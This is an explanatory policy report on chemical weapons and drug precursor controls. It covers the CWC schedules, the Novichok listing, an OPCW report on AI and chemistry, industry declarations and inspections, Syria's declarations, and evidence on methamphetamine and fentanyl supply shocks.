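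The European Union's sanctions rules on Syria restrict exports of additional chemicals that are widely used in industry but could be used there as precursors. Like the Dutch rule on brokering chemicals to Iraq, these restrictions apply to a single destination.

The general purpose criterion made every chlorine attack a violation, even though chlorine is unlisted. The OPCW could therefore send one mission to establish whether attacks had occurred and another to identify who was responsible. In 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty. These measures came too late to protect the victims, but they would have had no basis in a treaty that banned only listed chemicals.

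### The Novichok amendment

Novichok is the name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. In March 2018 somebody used one of them to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. British prosecutors have authorised charges against three Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies involvement.

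No schedule covered the agent, although Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations for fear of exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new kind of weapon. A former Soviet weapons chemist described the agents publicly in 2009, so secrecy does not fully explain why nobody proposed listing them until 2018.

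The amendment then went through these steps:

- 25 October 2018: Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1.
- 30 November 2018: Russia submitted a rival proposal with five parts, which included another class of nerve agents that the United States had studied in the Cold War.
- 14 January 2019: The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the three-country proposal by consensus.
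- 25 February 2019: The council declined to recommend the Russian proposal, because members disagreed about whether its fifth part met the Schedule 1 criteria.
- April 2019: Russia formally objected to the three-country proposal, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all member states.
- September 2019: Russia dropped the fifth part.
- 27 November 2019: The conference adopted both proposals by consensus.
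- 10 December 2019: The OPCW's Director-General notified all members.
- 7 June 2020: The changes took effect, 180 days after that notice.

This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. It bound every member automatically, without ratification. Even so, it took more than 19 months from the first proposal and 27 months from the Salisbury attack.

The attack was illegal even before these agents were listed, since any use of a poison to kill people violates the general purpose criterion. In June 2020, the new entries came under routine supervision. The one-tonne cap and the transfer rules now applied to them, and states working with these agents had to declare the facilities concerned. The first annual declarations were due by 2 October 2020 under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Inspectors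 also gained a clear reason to train and equip themselves to test for these agents.

The delay meant that some facilities might never be declared, because a state does not have to declare a facility for newly listed chemicals if it has already dismantled it. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, the Novichok agents originated. Russia had by then finished destroying its declared stockpile, which gave it another reason to close the site. If Russia had demolished the buildings by June 2020, the amendment did not require it to say what had happened inside them.

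Listing these agents also did not end their use. In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a different Novichok agent. A schedule designed to reveal plants and stockpiles is unlikely to reveal a few doses held by an intelligence service.

### The OPCW's report on artificial intelligence

Listing works best when new agents appear rarely, as they did between 1997 and 2018. Software that designs molecules may change that. An OPCW working group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying the implications for the treaty. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that such software may point to dangerous chemicals, or ways of making them, that fall outside the schedules.

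The group's concern is partly about skill. Making a nerve agent has always required practical experience as well as materials and equipment, and design software can now do some of the planning that used to need an expert. The report cites a 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model as an example. The group adds that when customers can also send their designs to an automated laboratory over the internet, records of who bought which chemicals may give officials only partial information.

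None of the group's 16 recommendations is to add chemicals to the schedules. Most of those that concern misuse are about seeing it earlier. The group wants the OPCW to:

- keep monitoring AI and automated laboratories, and build the expertise to assess them
- maintain a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, especially tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and warn these companies about the risks
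- form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals
- draw up signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities can look for

These are modest steps, and the group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. A company that receives its warning can ignore it or add identity checks. Some of the tools are open-source programs that people run on their own computers, where no company can see the queries.

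The most ambitious recommendation is that the OPCW should use AI to study the chemicals closest to known agents and find gaps in the schedules before anyone exploits them. This would help inspectors and laboratories prepare. But it would also produce secrets that the OPCW could not easily act on, since adding a chemical to a public schedule reveals that it is worth making. Western governments faced the same choice over Novichok in the 1990s and kept quiet. Family entries reduce the problem somewhat, because they can cover a whole class without singling out its most dangerous member.

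Heydenrych argues in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that the treaty's implementation could move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, with AI analysing large amounts of data for signs of danger. The paper reports on a conference about AI and the treaty that the OPCW and Morocco held in Rabat in October 2024. A risk-based approach could help inspectors decide which plants to visit. It would be less useful at a border, where an officer who stops a shipment has to give the owner a reason, and a computer's risk score is harder to explain or challenge than an entry on a schedule.

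### The ban without the lists, and the lists without the ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, like the chemical treaty, bans weapons by purpose, but it has no lists. The Soviet Union's secret biological programme therefore gives a rough idea of what could happen under the chemical treaty without them. The chemical treaty also differs in having an inspectorate with a right of access, but inspectors need to know where to start. Without the lists, governments would have to supervise every toxic chemical in industry or leave each company to decide which of its products might interest a weapons maker.

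The schedules also make some cases much easier to prove. If inspectors find an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical at a plant, the government has to account for it, and the inspectors need not show that anyone planned an attack. They would have to establish what chlorine was for if they found that instead. Listing therefore helps most with chemicals that have few lawful uses, because an unexplained stock of them is already suspicious. It helps much less with the general-purpose inputs in Schedule 3, which millions of people use in some form and any member state may buy.

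The treaty would be far weaker if it banned only the chemicals on its lists and had no general purpose criterion. Syria could have dropped chlorine, which is unlisted, on its towns without violating the treaty, and anyone with a new agent could have used it legally until the members agreed to list it. States would also have had a strong reason to look for weapons just outside the lists and to keep them secret.

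If the treaty consisted only of lists, amendments would decide what was legal, and a government accused of using a weapon could delay the ban on it. In April 2019, Russia objected to listing the Salisbury agent, which moved the decision to a conference seven months later. The delay postponed declarations and inspections under the existing treaty, but with lists alone, the agent itself would have stayed legal until the conference.

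## Declarations and inspections in the chemical industry

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member state to report each year on the parts of its chemical industry that could help make a weapon. OPCW inspectors then visit a sample of the sites to check the reports. Of the 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024, 4,617 were "other chemical production facilities", the treaty's name for plants that make organic chemicals not listed in its schedules (OPCW, 2025). Article VI covers them because their equipment could also make toxic chemicals or precursors.

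### One plant's annual return

Suppose a company in England makes 900 tonnes a year of a paint ingredient that is not listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is a discrete organic chemical, a class that includes nearly every carbon compound. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the treaty covers a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The second threshold is lower because many chemical weapons contain one of those elements.

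A site that passes the 30-tonne threshold has to file a return. Inspectors can visit only if it makes more than 200 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the 4,617 declarable plants of this type and the 4,441 that are open to inspection.

Each member state has a national authority, a government office that collects declarations and deals with the OPCW. About 350 organisations report to the British authority each year. The paint-ingredient company reports where its site is, who owns it, how many plants there make organic chemicals, which product groups those chemicals belong to and roughly how much the site makes. The company does not have to describe its manufacturing process.

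The national authority must send the country's returns to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. Companies that handle larger amounts of scheduled chemicals must also forecast the next year's activity. In 2025, 66 British organisations reported making discrete organic chemicals, down from 153 in 1998. The government also received 253 returns for amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals too small for a full declaration, and reported them to the OPCW as national totals.

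### The visit and the report

The OPCW selects sites for inspection with an algorithm that accounts for the risk suggested by a site's declaration and the date of any earlier inspection. If it selects the paint-ingredient plant, the national authority telephones the company at least five days before the inspectors arrive. A Schedule 2 site gets only 48 hours' notice.

A team of two to four inspectors flies in with its equipment in sealed bags, which British officials open and check against an approved list. At the plant, the company briefs the inspectors on the site and its products. They then walk through the production lines, laboratories and warehouses, and may also ask to see the waste treatment plant, the first-aid room and the fire station. They look for special air filters, gas detectors and unusual medicines, which a maker of paint ingredients would have little reason to keep.

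The rest of the visit is mostly paperwork. For an unlisted chemical, the inspectors check the previous year's declared total against production records, invoices and delivery notes. For a scheduled chemical, they also work out a mass balance, in which the amount the site made or bought must equal the amount it sold, used, lost as waste or still holds. If a site bought 50 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical and can account for only 44, it has to explain the missing six tonnes.

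An inspection of a plant like this one can last up to 24 hours, and writing the report can take up to another day. Inspectors seldom test samples, and did so in six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. When they do, the site's own staff take the samples while the inspectors watch.

The company and the national authority can correct the draft report before the inspectors sign it. Any problem goes into the report under one of these headings:

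- **Gather further information:** a small difference between the return and the site, such as an outdated owner's name
- **Issue requiring further attention:** a more serious error, such as a plant missing from the return, which the state must correct
- **Uncertainty:** too little access or too few records for inspectors to rule out diversion or the production of Schedule 1 chemicals

### Trade secrets and the bargain with industry

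Inspectors at a chemical plant could learn trade secrets, such as how a reactor is arranged or who buys the product. The treaty therefore lets companies use managed access, limiting what inspectors see without preventing them from doing their job. A company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, log off its computers, or let inspectors choose one filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. At the end of an inspection, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. Unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime in Britain.

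A company that covers its equipment still has to show that it is obeying the treaty, and the UK government warns firms that routine use of managed access will arouse suspicion.

The British government consulted the chemical industry intensively before the treaty took effect, and the treaty's terms were fairly easy for companies to accept. Companies file an annual return, which doesn't delay sales as an export licence can, and most plants can expect few visits. Membership also let companies keep trading Schedule 2 chemicals with other members. These mild terms also weaken the checks, because a state that misused an ordinary plant would have five days to clean it before inspectors arrived.

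### How often inspectors come

The table shows the position at the end of 2024, based on the OPCW's annual report. The figures for 2025 inspections come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The average interval is the number of sites open to inspection divided by the number inspected in 2024.

| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Average interval | Inspected in 2025 |
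|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years | 130 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years | 200 |

With so few inspections, the OPCW sensibly concentrates on the sites whose chemicals are closest to weapons. It inspects makers of Schedule 3 chemicals about as rarely as makers of unlisted ones, although armies have used some Schedule 3 chemicals as weapons.

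Plants are inspected once every 32 years on average, but the interval varies between plants. If every plant had the same chance of inspection each year, regardless of earlier visits, about 73% would go a decade without one. In practice the chances differ, because the algorithm makes a repeat visit less likely and counts some sites as already inspected if the OPCW has visited them under another heading. They also differ between countries. From 2023 to 2025, an average of 69 British organisations a year declared discrete organic chemicals, and they received 13 inspections in total, or about one per organisation every 16 years. The interval for each British site may be longer, since one organisation can run several sites.

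The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. If all 31 additional inspections in 2027 went to plants making unlisted chemicals, the average time between inspections of those plants would fall to about 25 years. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's inspections.

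### Discrepancies in the returns

Exporting and importing states report separately, so the OPCW can compare their figures. For 2023, members reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The two states' reports disagreed for 567 of those 807 transfers, or 70%. The mismatches involved 89 states.

With so many mismatches, the OPCW cannot rely on the returns to trace large shipments, and a diverted cargo would be hard to pick out among hundreds of ordinary errors. But the figure does not mean that 567 shipments went missing. If a cargo leaves port in December and arrives in January, the two governments may report it in different years. Governments may also collect different information. Britain requires companies to report any quantity of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, so its totals may include small sales that the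 importing country does not count. The OPCW's annual report does not break the mismatches down by size or cause.

States' declarations match much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, whose transfers require advance notice. For 2023, both the sending and receiving states had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers. This would be difficult to repeat with Schedule 3 chemicals, of which member states traded about 569,000 tonnes that year.

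Matching returns would still not prove that the buyer used the chemical lawfully. When Iraq bought precursors through its oil-refining organisation, it disguised what they were for, but the exporter and the importer could both have recorded the sale accurately.

The inspection results look much better than the trade figures, since none of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 recorded an uncertainty. The two results are compatible because inspectors compare a site's declaration with the site's own records and do not check whether two governments' figures agree. The absence of uncertainties shows that inspectors generally got the access and documents they needed, but not that the declarations were accurate. Eleven inspections raised issues requiring further attention, and 108 led to a recommendation that the state provide more information in its declarations. Inspectors also found that three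 of the plants should not have been subject to inspection, because their declarations were wrong.

Recording an uncertainty suggests to every member that the inspected state is breaking the treaty, so there is also some pressure to avoid it. The company, its government and the inspectors all have reason to find the missing record before the report is final. In any case, good results at 200 sites are limited evidence about the other 4,872 that were open to inspection, and no evidence about sites missing from the returns.

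Many returns also arrive late. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 states had reported on their activities in 2025, compared with 76 at the same point a year earlier, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium filed its return for 2024 one day late, and Kuwait filed almost a year late. Lateness alone is a poor sign of evasion, but the OPCW cannot compare the exporting and importing states' figures for a shipment until it has both returns.

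Some governments may lack the legal power to collect accurate figures. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) reported that 131 of the 193 member states said they had passed laws covering all the basic measures the treaty requires. Another 36 had covered only some, and the remaining 26 had either passed no such law or sent no information. A state without such a law may be unable to require a company to report or to punish it for lying.

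### What the returns are good for

Even with these faults, the declarations give officials a baseline. If a customs officer or an intelligence service reports that a plant is making unusual purchases, the national authority can look up what the plant said it made last year. In 2024, governments updated the entries for 99.5% of declarable plants making unlisted chemicals, so the list is reasonably current for the plants on it.

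Collecting returns also puts officials in regular contact with companies. British officials visit newly declared Schedule 2 sites above the reporting threshold to explain the rules, so a manager who later receives a strange order knows whom to call. This benefit is probably underrated, because a catch-all clause depends on the same managers to report suspicious buyers.

A declaration also commits the company or state to a statement that others can later prove false. A British company can face prosecution if it keeps inadequate records or refuses inspectors proper access. A state cannot be prosecuted this way, but other member states can use a false declaration against it.

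### Syria's incomplete declaration

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it had to declare its entire weapons programme. This initial declaration is separate from the annual industrial returns, but both rely on the state to report what exists. The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared but could never verify that the declaration was complete.

OPCW specialists found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration and raised 26 issues with the government from 2014 onwards. Syria amended its declaration 20 times in response, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six more chemical agents. Only seven of the issues had been resolved by the end of 2024.

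Inspectors had much wider access in Syria than they have at an ordinary chemical plant. A November 2016 decision required them to inspect two government research sites twice a year, with access to every room. They had completed 11 rounds by November 2024. In 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, and six years later Syria had still not given them enough information to close the matter. The visits did not uncover the weapons the government had hidden.

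Inspectors made much faster progress after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let them visit undeclared sites, interview weapons experts and copy tens of thousands of pages of documents. More than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, and by March 2026 the OPCW had visited 20 of them.

Evidence went missing despite the new government's cooperation. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, which they had asked the authorities to keep in place, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that somebody had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

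In May 2026, inspectors in Syria found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria added munitions, materials and sites to its declaration in June. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August and identified suspected weapons equipment in early November, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes the destruction as the first since 2014.

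It therefore took a change of government to find these weapons. The false declaration had still been useful, because inspectors could use it to decide which questions to press, and any weapon missing from it was evidence of a breach. It also contributed to the members' decision to suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021. They restored its voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, notes that 19 of the 26 issues were still unresolved on 29 June. Since the declaration was still incomplete, the members seem to have been rewarding cooperation.

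### Challenge inspections

Under the treaty, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at sites that state has not declared. The accused state gets 12 hours' notice, and inspectors can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can block the request.

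No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). For years, governments accused Syria of hiding weapons, but they used other means, including the OPCW's fact-finding mission and special inspections of two research sites there.

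A state may hesitate to request an inspection for several reasons. It has to name a location, which may reveal how it found out about the site. Twelve hours' notice may be long enough to move a small stock, and if inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The accused state may also retaliate with a request of its own. The threat of inspection alone may deter states from building secret plants, as supporters of the procedure can argue, but this is hard to confirm because a plant that was never built leaves no evidence. The threat also probably becomes less credible the longer states go without using the procedure.

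OPCW staff cannot make up for governments' reluctance. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains that they have no power to start an investigation, even when an allegation is credible. In March 2026 the Director-General called allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern. The OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more about them, so the matter remained with the member states.

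## Precursor controls on methamphetamine and fentanyl

Illegal drugs provide better evidence than weapons chemicals of what precursor controls achieve. Police laboratories test the purity of seized drugs, investigators record street prices, and hospitals and coroners count overdoses. If a control makes a drug scarce, these figures should change within months. Methamphetamine, a stimulant, and fentanyl, an opioid so strong that about two milligrams can kill, are especially useful cases because traffickers make both from chemicals rather than from poppy or coca crops.

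### Article 12 and its two tables

The 1988 UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances had 191 member states by November 2024. Article 12 requires them to keep listed chemicals out of illegal drug production while allowing ordinary trade. The convention's Table I lists mainly chemicals close to a finished drug, such as ephedrine, a decongestant that traffickers turn into methamphetamine. Table II lists mainly solvents and acids that industry uses in large volumes. The two tables cover 51 chemicals, according to *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment* (2025), an annual report by the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties.

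Exporting states must notify an importing country before each shipment of a Table I chemical leaves, if that country has asked for notice. The notice names the seller, buyer, chemical and quantity, so officials can check whether the buyer exists and has a lawful use for that much. Governments exchange these notices through INCB's online system. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the system monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025.

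In March 2025 one such notice led officials to stop three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of the drug. INCB's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) notes that this chemical had joined Table I only the previous December. Before then, the treaty would not have required a notice. But a notice helps only if somebody checks the buyer properly. INCB also reports the suspected diversion of a tonne of ephedrine and a related decongestant, even though the exporting country had sent a notice.

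A member state or INCB can propose listing a new chemical. INCB then assesses how much illegal producers use it, how much lawful industry needs it, and how easily each could switch to something else. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 states, decides by a two-thirds vote, and the listing takes effect 180 days after the UN notifies members. The Commission approved its 2024 additions on 19 March and they took effect on 3 December, which gave traffickers more than eight months to stock up or look for alternatives.

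### Fentanyl precursors and their substitutes

By the end of 2024 the Commission had added seven fentanyl precursors to Table I. The listings took effect in three steps:

- October 2017: two chemicals
- November 2022: three more
- December 2024: two more

Lawful trade in most of these chemicals is small. In the year to November 2024, governments notified one another of 900 kg of the most widely traded one, which drug companies use to make medical fentanyl. Recorded trade in another was two grams, so any large stock of it is suspicious. Listing that chemical has not cut off the supply, which INCB suspects comes from unregistered sellers. Authorities seized more than 580 kg of it in 2023, nearly all in Mexico and the United States.

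Traffickers also order substitutes. INCB uses the term "designer precursor" for a close relative of a listed chemical made specifically to avoid the controls. (Chip companies later redesigned processors in much the same way to fall below American export limits.) Some designer precursors are disguised forms of listed chemicals that a chemist can easily convert back. In 2023 American officials seized 6 kg of a disguised fentanyl precursor that even the 2024 additions do not cover.

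Governments told INCB about more than 500 incidents in the year to November 2024, involving 147 different chemicals, only 18 of which were in the treaty's tables. This tally ignores weight, so a few grams of a new chemical count as much as ten tonnes of a listed precursor. It is also weak evidence about fentanyl, because governments reported only one seizure of a fentanyl precursor through this system in the first ten months of 2024. Reporting is poor in general, with only 81 of the treaty's 191 members filing their annual return for 2023 on time.

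INCB has two voluntary tools for unlisted chemicals. It keeps a watch list of individual chemicals and some groups of related ones, and it runs a separate notification system that 42 governments use. China uses this system for an industrial solvent that is also a precursor of the sedative drug GHB, and reported stopping 39 shipments of it in 2022, almost 510,000 litres in all, and 19 more in 2023. A government can therefore police an unlisted, widely traded chemical, but the treaty does not oblige it to.

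### Single chemicals or whole families

In 2024, the Commission also added 16 designer precursors from two chemical families, all used to make amphetamine-type drugs. Authorities had seized about 100 tonnes of chemicals from these families in 2023, although one family was already partly listed. INCB called the decisions the first of their kind.

The drug table's entries are narrower than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention that cover whole families of chemicals. The table names each variant in a footnote to the parent chemical, so any variant that nobody thought to name is unlisted. But named variants are easier to check, as on the Australia Group's list of weapons precursors. Officers do not yet have dedicated customs codes, which are due in 2028.

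Listing a family of chemicals puts little burden on lawful business if none of its members has a lawful use, as with these 16 chemicals. In such cases, the Commission could safely go further and cover unnamed variants. If some members have ordinary uses, a broad entry would burden lawful businesses, as the weapons treaty's largest family burdens textile plants. It is then better to name single chemicals, even though this leaves some variants uncontrolled.

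Neither approach prevents traffickers from moving a step back in the production chain. In 2019 China put all fentanyl-related drugs under control as a class, so it no longer had to ban each new variant separately. Mexican criminal groups then bought precursors from Chinese companies and made the drug themselves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). Each further step back brings producers closer to ordinary industrial chemicals, as happened when Iraq tried to make its own weapons precursors.

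### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursors for methamphetamine made in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used the closures as a natural experiment, comparing prices, purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests before and after them, mostly with data from California. Because the supply fell suddenly on a known date, slow changes in drug use or policing cannot easily explain what followed.

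The table gives their main results. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* also describes the recovery.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Approximate time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | 18 months |

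Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell 55%, so the drop in hospital admissions was not just a change in how doctors recorded cases. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Prices recovered after four months, but purity took much longer. Buyers who paid the old price for a weaker drug were still paying more for the methamphetamine in it, so prices alone understated how long the shortage lasted. Hospital admissions stayed low after prices recovered, which suggests that purity was the better measure of the shortage.

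If hospital admissions recovered at a steady rate over the 18 months, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a large benefit from closing two companies, but other suppliers eventually filled the gap. Thirty years later, in 2025, methamphetamine was the drug American forensic laboratories identified most often, with 323,404 reports by the DEA's count.

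### Did the fentanyl trade suffer a supply shock?

American opioid deaths fell by about a third, from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, according to *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues offered a possible explanation in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science in January 2026. They argued that there had been a serious disruption in the supply of fentanyl, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

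They could not compare North America with a similar place that had no disruption, so they looked for signs of shortage in separate sets of records. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, summarises most of them:

- **Purity:** Seized fentanyl powder was about 25% pure at its peak in 2023 and about 11% by the end of 2024.
- **Seizures:** Laboratory reports of fentanyl fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.
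- **Users' complaints:** On the website Reddit, people who use fentanyl began to write about a "drought" in July 2023.
- **Canada:** Opioid deaths there also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023.

In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter report that "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads in the main fentanyl forum from January 2020 to June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 from then until October 2024. The rate rose 27-fold. Some of the increase in complaints may come from users repeating a word that had become popular, but they had little reason to invent a shortage.

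Canada is the main reason to suspect a cause in China. Mexican groups sell finished fentanyl to the United States, while Canadian producers mostly import precursors and make their own. A crackdown at the Mexican border or a war between cartels should therefore have left Canada largely unaffected. The United States and Canada also have very different drug policies, but producers for both markets depend on Chinese chemicals.

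Before a November 2023 summit between presidents Biden and Xi, the United States and China agreed on a campaign against companies tied to the fentanyl trade. Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and restricted about 55 more synthetic substances. The Chinese embassy in Washington told The Philadelphia Inquirer that by August 2025 China had shut 286 companies, made more than 500 others delete sales information, and removed about 160,000 advertisements. The DEA reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled precursors to customers abroad.

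However, deaths began to fall in mid-2023, months before the summit. Humphreys suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug-policy expert at the Brookings Institution, doubts this, because relations with Washington were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted credit. China's formal controls came even later, in September 2024, when it listed the three precursors added to the UN table in 2022. If Chinese action started the decline, it must have done so through informal pressure on sellers, which is plausible but leaves little public evidence.

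### Rival explanations

Reuter, one of the paper's co-authors, told EMS1 that falling demand was an unlikely cause because prices had not dropped. Others point to a slower change in who uses opioids. American doctors wrote 46.8 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2019 and 37.5 in 2023, and *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* suggests that fewer people were becoming addicted as a result. It cites a model published in 2022 that predicted opioid deaths would peak in 2023. A gradual decline in new users explains a peak fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for deaths falling by a third in one year.

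*Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain* (Austin, Timbs and Potter, 2026) compares shipping records, seizures and deaths. It attributes much of the fall in deaths to a supply shock caused by law-enforcement operations that disrupted Mexican cartels, though it allows that precursor controls may have helped. This account does not easily explain the parallel fall in Canada.

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose. National purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, then fell by more than half over the next year. The table shows how monthly fentanyl death rates changed in each period.

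| US region | Change in deaths while purity doubled | Change in deaths while purity fell by half |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

Only the West fits the theory in both periods. Dasgupta and colleagues also showed how easily two trends can match by chance. Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, but inflation, which has no obvious way of causing overdoses, had a correlation of 0.63 with the same deaths. When Dasgupta and colleagues removed the shared trends, the correlation with inflation became negative.

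These are serious objections to using national purity as proof, but part of the critique also weakens the critics' own test. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures of more than 800 grams, which are usually purer than street drugs. Some of the apparent rise in purity may therefore reflect the change in sampling, which would not affect deaths. The test also uses periods of only 12 to 15 months and compares regional deaths with a single national figure for purity, so it could easily miss a real effect.

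After correcting for trends over the whole period, Dasgupta and colleagues still found a weak national link between purity and deaths. Each additional percentage point of purity was associated with 0.026 more monthly deaths per 100,000 people. Taken literally, this would mean that lower purity accounted for somewhat less than half of the fall in deaths from October 2023 to September 2024. The model failed one of their checks, so the estimate is only a rough indication that purity could matter a good deal without explaining the whole fall.

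Other causes cited as likely for the drop in fentanyl overdoses include wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone, better access to treatment, safer habits among users, and recovery from the pandemic. Dealers in some places also added sedatives to fentanyl, which made it less appealing. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* adds that lower purity is not the same as lower supply.

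A shortage probably contributed to the decline in deaths. Deaths fell by similar proportions in all four regions within a year, and users complained of scarcity at about the time deaths fell. The evidence that Chinese controls caused the shortage is weaker, and nobody has convincingly measured how much the controls contributed to the decline.

### What decides how long a shock lasts

Police have long known that a single seizure makes little difference. Jonathan Caulkins, another co-author of the Science paper, told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers "can usually just replace it". Closing a major supplier does more, especially if there are few others. The 1995 action worked because two companies had so much of the market, and its effect faded as producers found new sources. Fentanyl producers have far more suppliers, as China's hundreds of closures indicate, so acting against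 only two would probably have achieved very little.

The ease of substitution matters as much as the number of sellers. A producer needs only a willing manufacturer to get a disguised version of a listed chemical, while switching production methods takes more skill and time. Fentanyl producers still have other chemicals and methods available, yet Driscoll (2026), in *Study*, reports that the decline has lasted longer than experts expected. The Partnership to End Addiction criticised the Science paper for not explaining this.

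China's methods may be part of the explanation. Its authorities removed advertisements, closed companies and warned sellers about chemicals that could end up in drug production. A nervous seller may respond to such a warning by also refusing orders for unlisted substitutes, so the warning works more like a catch-all clause than a list. The effect depends on sellers continuing to fear punishment. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company still sold some controlled chemicals and that "it's not much trouble to do that".

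That makes the cooperation of the producing country essential, and China has often stopped cooperating when its relations with the United States worsened. Drug producers could also buy precursors from other countries with large chemical industries, such as India. Few governments have the staff and laws to supervise thousands of chemical companies, so a shortage that depends on one country's enforcement could end even if that country keeps its promises.

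### When a temporary control is worth its cost

The 1995 action closed two suppliers and halved methamphetamine-related hospital admissions for a time. The cost fell mainly on companies whose products were feeding an illegal market. Methamphetamine later came back, but that alone does not make the action a failure. The fair comparison is between the harm it prevented while it worked and what it cost.

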